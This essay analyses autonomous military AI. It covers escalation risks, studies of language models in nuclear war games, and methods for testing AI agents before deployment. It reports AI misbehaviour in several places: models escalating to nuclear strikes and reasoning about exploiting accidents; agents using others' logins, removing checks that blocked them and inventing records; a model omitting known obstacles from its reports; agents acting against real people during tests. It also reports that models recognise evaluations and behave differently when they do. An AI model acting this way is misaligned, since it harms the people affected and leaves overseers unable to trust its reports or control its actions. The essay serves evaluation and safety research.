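The argument for removing human approval is strongest for narrow, urgent jobs like those of Aegis and Patriot. Scale AI quotes Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, as saying that "a mere human brain" can't keep up with a swarm of 1,000 drones. If the drones arrived over 10 minutes and 20 operators had to approve every shot, each operator would have about 12 seconds per drone.

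Cyber defence can be faster still. If the number of infected computers doubles every minute, one becomes 1,024 in the 10 minutes an officer takes to approve disconnecting it. A program that disconnects computers within a second will sometimes pick a healthy one, which usually means somebody can't work for an hour. Disconnecting an air defence radar would be much worse, so the network's owner should exclude such machines in advance. Striking back at the computer an attack comes from is also different, because attackers often work through machines that belong to somebody else.

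Scale AI suggests that effects may justify a high degree of autonomy if they are time-critical, tightly bounded or largely reversible. This is too permissive because an effect has to meet only one of the three conditions. Launching nuclear missiles in response to a warning would be time-critical, but it couldn't be undone. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. An autonomous system that launched missiles in response to that warning would have started a nuclear war because of a sensor error.

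### What China is doing

Advocates of the argument from speed usually mean China when they say that rivals will remove people from military decisions. Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war built around AI, data and autonomous machines. Scale AI reports that China is developing an AI planning system, which Chinese writings call a "command brain". It also reports that China is using models such as DeepSeek in experiments with war games, battle planning and intelligence analysis. Scale AI also lists truck-launched drone swarms, four-legged ground robots and missiles that recognise targets with little human direction.

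Scale AI wants the Pentagon to buy more AI and calls China's progress its strongest argument, so its account of that progress needs checking. It says China launched 81 projects using large language models in the first half of 2024, but these were government projects in general, not specifically military ones. It also says China last fought a large war in 1979, against the Soviet Union, but that war was against Vietnam. It does acknowledge that many Chinese systems are immature and that China has trouble integrating them.

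Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military published. According to The Decoder, these show that China is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. A procurement request shows what an army wants to buy, but not necessarily whether the product works or whether an officer has to approve what it does.

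This evidence supports the claim that China wants faster decisions, but it doesn't show that China has removed people from decisions to attack. The Communist Party insists on close control of the army, which may make its leaders reluctant to let software decide. But software might appeal to leaders who don't trust their officers' judgement. A Chinese planner who read the American documents would find the phrase "speed wins" and a forecast of AI that initiates actions, and could easily conclude that the Americans were about to remove people from their own decisions to attack.

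### When mutual restraint holds

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks. Each cell in the table shows the value of the result to the United States first and to China second, with higher numbers being better. If both remove approval, neither gains an advantage, and both run a greater risk of an accidental war.

| | China keeps approval | China removes approval |
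|---|---|---|
| **US keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, X |
| **US removes approval** | X, 0 | 1, 1 |

The outcome depends on X, the payoff to a state that removes human approval while the other keeps it. If X is 4, each state does better by removing approval, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps approval, and 1 instead of 0 if the other removes it. Both states therefore end up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept approval. The argument from speed is based on this case.

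If X is only 2, a state that expects its rival to keep approval should keep its own. If it expects the rival to remove approval, it should remove its own too, because 1 is better than 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps approval, the state gets 3*p* on average by keeping its own and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, by removing it. Keeping approval is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Restraint then depends on trust, and exaggerated claims about what the rival is doing can destroy that trust.

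The result of 0 for a side that keeps human approval when its rival doesn't may also be too low. Scale AI describes a Chinese idea called "counter-AI warfare", which uses decoys and disguised signals to fool an enemy's AI. A slower side that is good at this might do fairly well against a rival whose systems attack without human approval. If its result were 1.5 instead of 0, and X were 2, each side should keep human approval whatever the other did. So a state doesn't necessarily have to copy its rival, even if the rival really has removed human approval.

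The cycle times suggest that a state gains little from removing human approval for most air strikes, because doing so saves little time. It may gain a lot when attacking launchers and other targets that soon disappear. It also gains a lot from automating the defence of its ships against missiles, but its rival has less reason to object to that than to automated attacks.

Even when a state would gain by removing human approval while its rival keeps it, both can continue to keep it if they expect to face each other for years and can detect cheating. Suppose each state gets 3 points a year while both keep approval. A state that removes it gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and does the same, and 1 a year after that. Over ten years, keeping approval gives a state 30 points if its rival also keeps it. Cheating gives it 13 if the rival finds out after one year, and 31 if the rival takes seven.

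If states agree to require an approval step before military AI systems act, cheating will be very hard to detect. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They argue that no comparable measurement exists for AI. An approval step may be one setting in a program, which a state could show to inspectors and switch off after they leave.

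### Escalation between automated systems

Software on two opposing sides could start a battle that nobody wanted, even if each program follows its rules. Suppose a drone with a navigation fault drifts across a border and the other side's defence system jams it. The software on the drone's side treats the jamming as a sign of attack and switches on its missile radars. The other side's software treats those radars as a reason to fire.

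If two states each answer the other's last move with 10% more force, the force doubles after about seven moves. If their staffs take six hours over each move, the doubling takes nearly two days, during which the two presidents can phone each other. If software makes a move every minute, it takes seven minutes. The escalation comes from the rule each side follows, since faster replies would end the clash sooner if each side answered with 10% less force. Speed shortens the time in which somebody can notice the pattern and change the rule.

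The usual analogy for rapid escalation between automated military systems is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report that September by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, the market was already nervous when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close.

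In the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A military conflict would have neither safeguard, because no neutral body can pause both armies and nobody can undo a missile strike.

The comparison with the flash crash exaggerates the danger in some ways. Moving aircraft and reloading launchers takes an army far longer than the second in which a trading program can sell thousands of contracts. People still approve most attacks, and a government can decide not to respond. A conflict as fast as the flash crash is most plausible in cyberspace and electronic warfare, or where armed drones and automatic defences already face each other at close range.

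### War games with language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play the leaders of states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), five GPT-4-generation models ran invented countries while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz say that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. They also cite a 2025 study by Xu and others in which some of 12 newer models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

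Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, and the two actions took effect together. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers to show which was more extreme.

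At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a full-scale nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear move, the other side's next action was less extreme only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons about one time in six and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. The deadline was a turn after which the game would end and any loss would be final. It didn't give the models less time to think, so the result is better evidence of how they act when facing a last chance than of whether hurried decisions are more dangerous. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had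 different storylines, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

Payne's simulation also randomly replaced some of the players' choices with more extreme actions, and the opponent couldn't tell that these were accidents. The post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals include the 46 accidents across the 21 games. They made up about 7% of all choices, but each could have provoked further escalation. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and two of those were accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. Running the games again without accidents would show how much of the 95% the models would have reached on their own.

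The simulation caused at least one accident in 86% of games. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* misreported this figure as the share of games in which the models chose actions more extreme than their own reasoning supported.

Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. He told the models that territory would decide who won and, in some instructions, that an opportunity might not come again. Critics writing in War on the Rocks consider games between language models a "category error" if the aim is to learn how people would act, because war games exist to study human thinking. That objection is weaker if the aim is to learn what a model might recommend to a general. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on an Arctic war game, found that commercial models playing Russia tended to behave too rationally and could underrepresent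 a leader's psychology and political volatility.

Payne's games also had no human players for comparison, and people have escalated in war games too. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* describes Proud Prophet, an American game of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its participants. Before Payne's games, Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game offered no nuclear options.

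League and Dawson (2026) found more restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI models play both sides in a crisis between two invented nuclear powers with a border dispute. Over several turns the models made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected the escalation that Rivera and Payne had found, and they then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

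For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose an action in single-question scenarios on several nuclear issues, and collected about 380,000 answers. Some of the researchers were Scale AI employees. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

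These results are closer to Payne's than they look. His games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices by the two players combined. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, at least one side would attack in about 47% of games, which is half the rate Payne found. Accidents, deadlines and the models' reactions to each other could explain much of the rest, but nobody has tested how much each contributed.

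The models' inconsistency may matter more to a headquarters than their average answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. In 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore give the same model the same crisis prompt, and only one might be advised to make a nuclear threat. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

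Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more likely danger is that leaders rely on a model's advice when they are short of time. Jacobs reports that Tong Zhao of Princeton University said planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely short.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea.

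Restraint is probably easier in nuclear launch decisions than elsewhere, because a state with missiles hidden in submarines can still retaliate after an attack and gains little by letting software launch them a few minutes sooner. The Lima statement is only a political promise, with no inspections and no definition of control. It doesn't cover the software that warns a president of an attack or drafts the options for responding, nor the conventional weapons with which a nuclear crisis would probably begin.

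In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios. The two governments planned their next exchange by November, but they had not agreed to limit what either may automate.

Talks between rival states could still be useful. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for treaties that limit military AI, and instead discuss measures that Cold War rivals used to reduce risk through openness. Each side could, for example, tell the other which of its defences fire automatically and how close a drone can come before they do.

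An incident channel would also let a state tell its rival that an accident had happened, which Payne designed his games to keep hidden from the other side. If a faulty drone crossed a border, its owner could report the fault. The other side might reasonably suspect a trick, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini both reasoned about how to exploit their own accidents. Sharing the drone's flight records within minutes would make the report more convincing, but this would help only if the other side's system waited that long before firing.

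## Testing decision quality and safety before deployment

The owner of an automated defence should test it before a crisis to learn whether it will wait before firing. Testing is harder when the system has read more than the people judging it. Suppose an agent goes through 40,000 reports overnight and concludes that the enemy has hidden a missile launcher in a particular barn. The officers reviewing its conclusion have read 200 of those reports. If they disagree with the agent, they may have spotted a mistake, or the agent may have used evidence in reports they haven't read.

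Testers can check an agent's decisions without reading everything it read. They can wait to see what happens, use past cases whose outcomes are known, hide a launcher themselves so they know where it is, ask experts to compare plans, or have an opponent try to beat the system.

### Scoring forecasts

If the agent gives a 90% chance that a drone will photograph a launcher outside the barn at dawn, anyone can check at dawn. The Brier score, which the ForecastBench contest uses to compare people with AI models, turns many such checks into one number:

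score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Testers average the scores over many forecasts, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A confident forecaster loses much more by being wrong than they gain by being right. Someone who always says 90% scores better than someone who always says 70% only if the events happen more than 80% of the time.

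If events happen in a share *p* of cases and a forecaster always gives the probability *f*, the average score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term comes from chance, and the forecaster can't reduce it without a way to tell the cases apart. The first term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The hypothetical image program gave each of ten vehicles a 90% chance of being a launcher, but only six were. Its Brier score on those ten would be 0.33, where lower is better. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The analysts who said 65% and were right about two vehicles in three would score about 0.22, although they found far fewer launchers.

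When targets are rare, a useless system can get a good Brier score, which is the mean squared error of its probability forecasts. If 20 of 2,000 vehicles are launchers, a system that gives every vehicle a 1% chance of being a launcher scores 0.0099, where 0 is perfect. Testers should therefore report how much a system improves on that baseline. A system that scored 0.006 on the same vehicles would have reduced the error by about 39%. Testers also need many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated system makes 100 forecasts of 90%, its expected score is 0.09, but luck can easily move it to 0.07 or 0.11.

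A bigger problem in war is that some forecasts are never checked. An army that bombs a barn rated 90% likely to hide a launcher may learn from the wreckage whether the system was right, but nobody visits a barn rated 20%, so a launcher hidden there never counts as an error. Sending drones to a random sample of low-rated sites would help. Plans have no similar remedy, because once a commander chooses one, nobody sees how the others would have gone.

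### Replaying old cases

In a replay, testers give the system a file as it stood on a past date and compare its answer with what investigators later established. For example, they could give it the outdated database entry for the school in Minab, the 2018 satellite image and the analyst's note from 2019, and see whether the system raises an alarm.

But if a model was trained after the strike, its training data probably includes news reports about it, and the model may identify the school from memory. This is leakage, where the answer reaches the system by a route that won't exist in real use. Leakage can also happen if the system's search tool finds a report written after the event. Testers can reduce it by choosing secret cases or cases from after the model's training data ends. They can also alter a case file so that the evidence shows the building is a barracks. A system that still calls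 it a school is relying on memory of the case instead of the evidence in the file.

AI developers already run replays on a large scale. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which an unreleased model continues recent conversations that have been stripped of identifying details. In related work, OpenAI researchers tested whether older conversations still bring out current failures, since people now use AI differently. They had five models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 older conversations from a public collection. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five, graded all the replies in 19 categories of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared the results with failure rates in actual use. Similarly, an army that prepares for a naval war by replaying files from Afghanistan may not find the failures that would occur in that war.

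Replaying records of past operations tests an AI system's judgements better than its plans, because the records contain only what the enemy did at the time. If the system had struck somewhere else, the enemy might have reacted differently.

### Simulated wars

Testers who build a simulation decide where to put launchers and schools, so they know the right answers without reading any reports. The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment used simulated problems to compare plans, but it didn't test whether software would choose unlawful targets.

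Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested language models in a simulated air war between six invented countries. Each model played 30 simulations of 14 turns, controlling all six countries. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on military targets, on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Deliberately attacking the civilian targets would break the rule that armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants.

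| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian strikes came in clusters. Gemini 2.5 made about 27 in total, all in five simulations. The other two models also averaged about five in each simulation that had any. A test that asked each model isolated questions could easily miss this clustering.

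Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each dual-use or civilian strike, based on three past attacks of the same type. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The individual estimates are rough, but the rise suggests that a short test would make these models look more careful than they are.

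Changing only the region in the scenario also changed some results. Gemini 2.5 struck dual-use targets 82% more often when the war was set in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Testers should vary such details, because a system whose targeting changes with the region in a test may do the same in a real war.

The models are old by now, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use will behave. No human officers played, so it's unknown whether a human staff would have done better. With only 30 simulations per model, the difference in civilian strikes between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance.

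The list also labelled every target correctly, so the benchmark measured whether a model would bomb a hospital that was labelled as a hospital. At Minab, the record listed a school as a military site. The benchmark can't detect whether a model would act on that kind of error, so a military needs a separate test with wrong labels.

### Simulated networks

Cyber ranges, simulated networks that testers let an agent attack, provide an unusually clear measure of success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

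AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, is the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in all 12 of its runs. It comes close to solving the problem of judging a system that knows more than its judges, because success is easy to check however the agent achieves it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute didn't deliberately plant a route into the network, so it had no reference solution to compare with. It checked only whether the agent had recovered one particular administrator's password data. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this range were below about 78%.

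Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run cost about $50. Since the specialists who designed the test misjudged how long it would remain unsolved, a defence ministry shouldn't rely on its own guess about what a model can't do.

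Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the range still differed from a defended network, including that no people or AI systems responded to the attack, the testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and the goal was narrow. The result shows that the models can get through these particular defences, but a military buyer would also need to know whether they can do it while defenders are trying to remove them from the network.

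### Experts and opponents

Most military plans can't be tested against a clear sign of success, such as a stolen password. Testers can instead ask a panel of experienced officers to compare a staff's plan with the system's plan for the same problem, without saying which is which. Both plans should have the same format and about the same length. The testers should also ask the officers to guess who wrote each plan. If the officers usually guess correctly, their ratings may reflect their opinion of AI rather than the quality of the plans.

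Suppose the panel prefers the system's plan in 60 of 100 problems. If the plans were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the result would be promising but not conclusive. The officers on the panel can also take a week to check a plan that the system produced in a minute, which partly makes up for how much less they can read.

Experts can still rate a good idea poorly because it is unfamiliar. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. Experts can also prefer a bad plan that follows the doctrine they all learned.

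A live opposing force tests whether a plan works against people who are trying to make it fail. The opponents hide launchers, build decoys and jam radios, while the testers know where everything is and can check what the system finds. The opponents should get to study the system and try again, because a real enemy will do the same. If the system finds 80% of the launchers in the first week and 35% in the third, the 35% figure is a better guide to how it would perform in a long war.

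Organisers can spoil a trial by protecting the side they want to win. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the opposing force and used motorcycle couriers to avoid electronic eavesdropping. His simulated attack sank much of the American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what his side could do.

### Why rare disasters escape tests

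Live exercises are also expensive, so militaries never run many of them. A small number of exercises is least likely to reveal rare but terrible failures, such as firing on an airliner.

Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without such a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*. The last column below applies each limit to software that makes 1,000 recommendations an hour, the figure an American admiral gave for Maven.

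| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures at 1,000 recommendations an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 an hour |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 an hour |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 10 hours |

Testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000. At one live exercise a day, that would take 82 years. If one trial failed, they would need about 47,000 in total, with no further failures, to support the same limit.

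A computer can run 30,000 simulations in an afternoon, but the results put an upper bound on the failure rate only inside the simulator. The trials must also be independent. If testers run 10 scenarios 30 times each, and every run of a scenario has the same outcome, they effectively have 10 trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

Test results are much less reassuring when an enemy can deliberately trigger rare failures. Suppose an air defence system fires on friendly aircraft only when it receives a certain radio pulse, which occurs by accident on one flight in 10,000. There is about a 74% chance that the pulse would not occur in any of 3,000 test flights. An enemy who discovers the flaw can transmit the pulse repeatedly.

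Testers therefore have to search for such flaws deliberately. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language report, describes how OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour in other models. The agents found models that used other people's logins, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records without telling the user. This kind of search is good at showing that a failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it will.

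Engineers sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure by multiplying the rates of the more common errors that together cause it, which is accurate only if those errors are independent. If software nominates a protected building as a target once in 100 cases, and the officer reviewing its nominations overlooks one such mistake in 100, both errors will occur together in about 1 in 10,000 cases. But if the software and the officer rely on the same outdated database entry, the officer may overlook nearly all of these mistakes, and the rate will be close to 1 in 100.

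### Testing people and software together

Testing the software and the officers separately can't show how they will perform together, because the officers' mistakes depend on the software's. Suppose the software alone gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and officers alone get 200 wrong. If the officers accepted all of the software's good recommendations and corrected all the bad ones, the team would make no mistakes. If they instead corrected only 10 of the 100 bad recommendations and replaced 90 of the 900 good ones with bad decisions, the team would make 180 mistakes, 20 fewer than officers alone but 80 more than the software alone.

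A fair trial would compare officers who have the AI system with officers who have good ordinary software, and would also score the AI system by itself. Each crew should work under both arrangements, on different cases and in random order, so that practice doesn't favour either. The trial should also last long enough for the crews to get bored.

Some developers already test people and models together before release, though not for military decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a trial in which Anthropic had experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 on two problems, about viruses that infect bacteria and about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus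 5.5, an earlier model.

Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how original its ideas were. The experts could still be right that it saved them a lot of time, even if the result wasn't very practical. The 15 days are an estimate, but giving the same problems to experts without the model would measure the saving directly.

### What an update changes

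A test result applies to the version tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version. That difference alone would be weak evidence that the later version is better, since two equally good versions would show an improvement that large by chance about 18% of the time. But the later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done.

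An update can make a model better at one thing and worse at another. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were its most capable released models for cybersecurity. But they were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A headquarters that looked only at overall scores could install this update without noticing that the software had become more likely to omit known problems from its reports to officers.

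A new model, a new search tool, a redesigned display or a crew that has never worked with the software can each make old test results misleading. Retesting everything each time is expensive, and Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of release. If the army's full trials take three months, the army will either miss that target or use models it hasn't finished testing.

Tests also become less useful over time. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest individual hacking tasks every time, so those tasks can't measure improvement in the next model. Once developers have seen a test, they may also train their models on something similar. A military should keep some cases secret and use them only to check final versions.

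### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most when testers want to know how a system will behave when nobody is watching.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records of chats and computer work. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

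Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can do so may not think about whether it is being tested during a task, or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that noticing a test and changing behaviour because of it were only weakly linked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined had an internal signal separating tests from real use. A model can have such a signal without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so testers can't always tell when a model has noticed a test.

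A common worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Anthropic about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which held only in some cases. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little or no effect on their answers.

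*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better in tests than in real use.

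The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain why. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their success rates substantially. A military agent could similarly mistake a notice identifying a building as a school for a trick if it thinks the test is about resisting enemy deception.

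Hsu and Arnesen's comparison covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, together with the other studies, it suggests that testers can't just subtract a few points from a model's test results to estimate its real performance. Test results can be too high or too low, and the error may change with the next version.

Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this awareness appeared to affect at least one of the model's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse. One outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according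 to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Evaluation awareness does little to undermine tests of what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network, whatever it thought the purpose was. A failure to break in would be weaker evidence, since a model might hold back. Evaluation awareness undermines tests of restraint the most. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 300 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those for that reason. Only the other 60 trials, which the testers can't identify, are evidence of how it would behave in war. Sixty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, compared with 1% for 300 trials.

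Armed forces train with the same software they fight with, so an agent that has been through hundreds of exercises would have good reason to infer that the next attack is also an exercise. Testers should therefore check that it follows the same rules whether it classifies an attack as real or as an exercise, for example by giving it the same case with and without the label "exercise".

### A test plan for the launcher agent

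Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should judge specific military systems in specific uses, since an objection to one may not apply to another. Test results for one may not apply to another either, so this hypothetical test plan covers one agent in one job. The agent searches an archive for missile launchers, redirects two drones, and nominates targets to an officer, who must approve each strike.

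Before the trials begin, the army freezes the software version and writes down what counts as a failure, such as nominating a school as a target or taking another unit's drone. It also sets the scores that would end the project. If the army set them after the trials, officials who wanted the agent could call any score good enough.

| Stage | What a good result would establish | What it would not establish |
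|---|---|---|
| **1. Replay:** 400 past sightings from after the model's training data ends, some with outdated records | Its probabilities roughly match the outcomes, and it notices old or conflicting records | That its plans work, or that it can handle tactics the enemy hasn't used yet |
| **2. Simulation:** 30,000 varied runs, including searches for launchers that aren't there | With no failures, it exceeds its permissions in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 runs in the simulator | The same rate in war, especially if it recognises the simulator |
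| **3. Blind panel:** officers compare 100 pairs of search plans | Experienced officers think its plans are at least as good as a staff's | That the plans would find launchers an enemy is hiding |
| **4. Team trial:** 20 crews each judge 30 cases with the agent and 30 with ordinary software | Crews make clearly fewer mistakes with it, such as 14% instead of 20% | A small improvement, or how crews behave after months of relying on it |
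| **5. Opposing force:** 40 searches against people who use decoys and jamming, half of them after the opponents have studied the agent | It still works when capable opponents try to fool it | That disasters are rare, since 40 clean searches allow a failure rate of up to 7% |
| **6. Silent running:** three months on live intelligence, with its nominations hidden from the officers who choose targets | It copes with real data, and its behaviour matches the earlier stages | What happens once officers act on its advice and the enemy reacts |

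The simulator in stage 2 should be on a physically separate network. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took action against real people, and resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Searching for launchers that aren't there is an important test because impossible tasks were a major reason OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agent should report that it found nothing. If it borrows another unit's drone even once, the army should find out why before running the other stages, since the problem would not be visible in an average over 30,000 runs.

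Stage 4 could end the project even if the agent does nothing dangerous. If the crews make as few mistakes with a searchable archive and a shared map as they do with the agent, the army can buy those instead. If the agent alone does better than the crews who use it, the army should first look at the display and the training. That result wouldn't by itself justify removing the officer, because 600 cases are far too few to show how often the agent would make a catastrophic mistake alone.

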